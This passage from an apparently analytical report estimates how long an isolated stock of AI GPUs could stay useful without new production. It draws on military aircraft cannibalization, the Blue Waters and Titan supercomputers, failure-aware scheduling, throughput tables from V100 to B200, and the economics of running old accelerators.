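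If lasting failures really are rare, workshop capacity is unlikely to limit how long the stock keeps running. The two firms' capacity of 8,400 repairs a year could handle every failure among 420,000 GPUs if 2% failed each year. But if a shared defect, such as a bad resistor, disabled 20% of 140,000 GPUs in one year, the firms would need more than three years to repair all 28,000.

### Aircraft and an old supercomputer

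Air forces have for decades kept aircraft running with parts taken from other aircraft. GAO reported in 2001 that the US Navy and Air Force had recorded about 850,000 of these cannibalizations over five fiscal years, which added about 5.3 million hours of maintenance, or a little over six hours each. At six extra hours per repair, a site with 90 failed accelerators a year would need 540 more hours of labor, about a third of one technician's year, which a small site could manage.

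A slow repair system can keep much of a fleet out of service even when few machines are beyond repair. GAO reported in 2023 that only about 55% of the US F-35 fleet could fly its missions that March, well short of the program's goals. More than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair. The simple model does not include a repair queue, so it would not predict this kind of shortfall.

In one respect, the comparison with aircraft understates how long accelerators can stay useful. A mechanic has to ground an aircraft with an unsafe part, but an accelerator's owner can keep a GPU that crashes once a week and give it small jobs. If the owner can adapt the workload, losing one GPU in a thousand also reduces computing capacity by only a thousandth.

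In other respects, the comparison makes accelerators look easier to keep running than they are. US forces cannibalize aircraft while they wait for new parts, but a completely isolated accelerator owner will never get any. Aircraft makers also design most major parts so that mechanics can remove them, whereas an H100's memory stacks and die are bonded into the package. The share of aircraft ready to fly can recover when parts arrive, while a dead package is lost permanently.

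Blue Waters is a closer match. Its maker, Cray, had stopped producing that type of system more than five years before Bode and colleagues wrote, and no longer stocked replacement parts. Cray and its parent company, HPE, had anticipated this and stored several complete racks at the site for spares. Other customers had retired these racks. With them, Bode and colleagues expected to keep the whole system running for several more years. In the latest 12 months they reported, Blue Waters averaged one node failure a day among its more than 27,000 nodes.

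Those donor racks were available because their owners had moved on to newer computers. If production stopped everywhere, few owners would give up working accelerators, so most donors would be failed units. Old racks can therefore supply one isolated site but not the world's whole stock. Titan also depended on thousands of replacement GPUs from outside.

Accelerators also depend on other equipment in the server hall, such as the cooling system. On Blue Waters, the gaskets in the cooling pumps wore out and leaked refrigerant, and changes in water temperature strained the control valves. The crew eventually replaced all the gaskets and the arms that moved the valves. A site that runs out of gaskets could have to switch off working accelerators, so its calculation of spares has to cover the whole server hall.

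### Working units and useful computing power

A working GPU may still be too unreliable for some jobs. Zimmer and colleagues calculated the expected time before a GPU failed in a job using 4,000 of Titan's GPUs. It was 57 hours with only newer GPUs, 11 hours with only older ones, and 18.5 hours with an equal mix. Titan's operators therefore changed the order in which the scheduler assigned GPUs, so that large jobs got more of the reliable ones. Without any repairs, this change gave large jobs 33% more hours on those GPUs in simulations.

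Speed also matters. Cao and colleagues compared the second-hand V100s in their DumpsterCluster with later accelerators on two Llama models. The next table shows their results converted to output per GPU. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The last row uses their estimates for Chinese electricity.

| | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, trillions of operations a second | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
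| Tokens a second, 8-billion-parameter model | 1,750 | 12,451 | 29,343 | 62,651 |
| Tokens a second, 70-billion-parameter model | 12 | 1,080 | 2,486 | 4,631 |
| Electricity cost per token on the larger model, B200 = 1 | about 40 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1 |

On the smaller model, the 128 V100s matched nearly eight H100s. On the larger one, they produced less than one-eighth of the output of an eight-H100 server. Counting working GPUs would miss this difference. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the V100s ran the team's own software and the other GPUs ran different versions of a standard program, but software is unlikely to explain a two-hundredfold gap.

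The computing power an owner of A100s loses to failures is small compared with what others can gain by buying new hardware. If 800 of 1,000 A100s still work after five years, they do the work of about 187 B200s on the larger model. Perfect repair would have kept all 1,000 running, equal to about 233 B200s. A competitor who replaced all 1,000 A100s with B200s would still have more than four times as much computing power as the owner with perfect repair.

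Old accelerators can still earn more than they cost to run. Zeoli puts the rent of an A100 at $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and the cost of running it at about $0.40, most of which pays for data center space. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts that run into 2029 for A100s from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Cloud companies retired NVIDIA's K80, P100 and V100 after about seven to nine years, and in Zeoli's view, chip failure caused none of these retirements.

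In an open market, an old GPU takes up electricity and space that a newer one could use better. But an owner who can't get newer GPUs loses nothing by keeping the old ones running, as long as the work is worth more than the electricity. If power is short, the owner should run the H100s before the A100s and leave V100s for small models. The idle units can then serve as spares, so a site with little electricity may tolerate many failures before it loses any useful computing.

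Better software can partly make up for lost hardware. Analysts at Alpine Macro estimate that software can raise an A100 to two to three times its original speed (Fortune, 2025). If an owner lost 20% of their GPUs but doubled the speed of the rest, the stock would do 60% more work than when it was new. These gains are largest early on, so an owner whose A100s already run well-tuned software can't count on another doubling.

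New software also eventually stops supporting old chips. In August 2025, NVIDIA dropped support for the V100's generation in version 13.0 of CUDA, its programming platform. Existing programs keep running on older versions of CUDA, but an isolated owner who wants to run newer AI models on these GPUs may have to adapt the software without NVIDIA's help.
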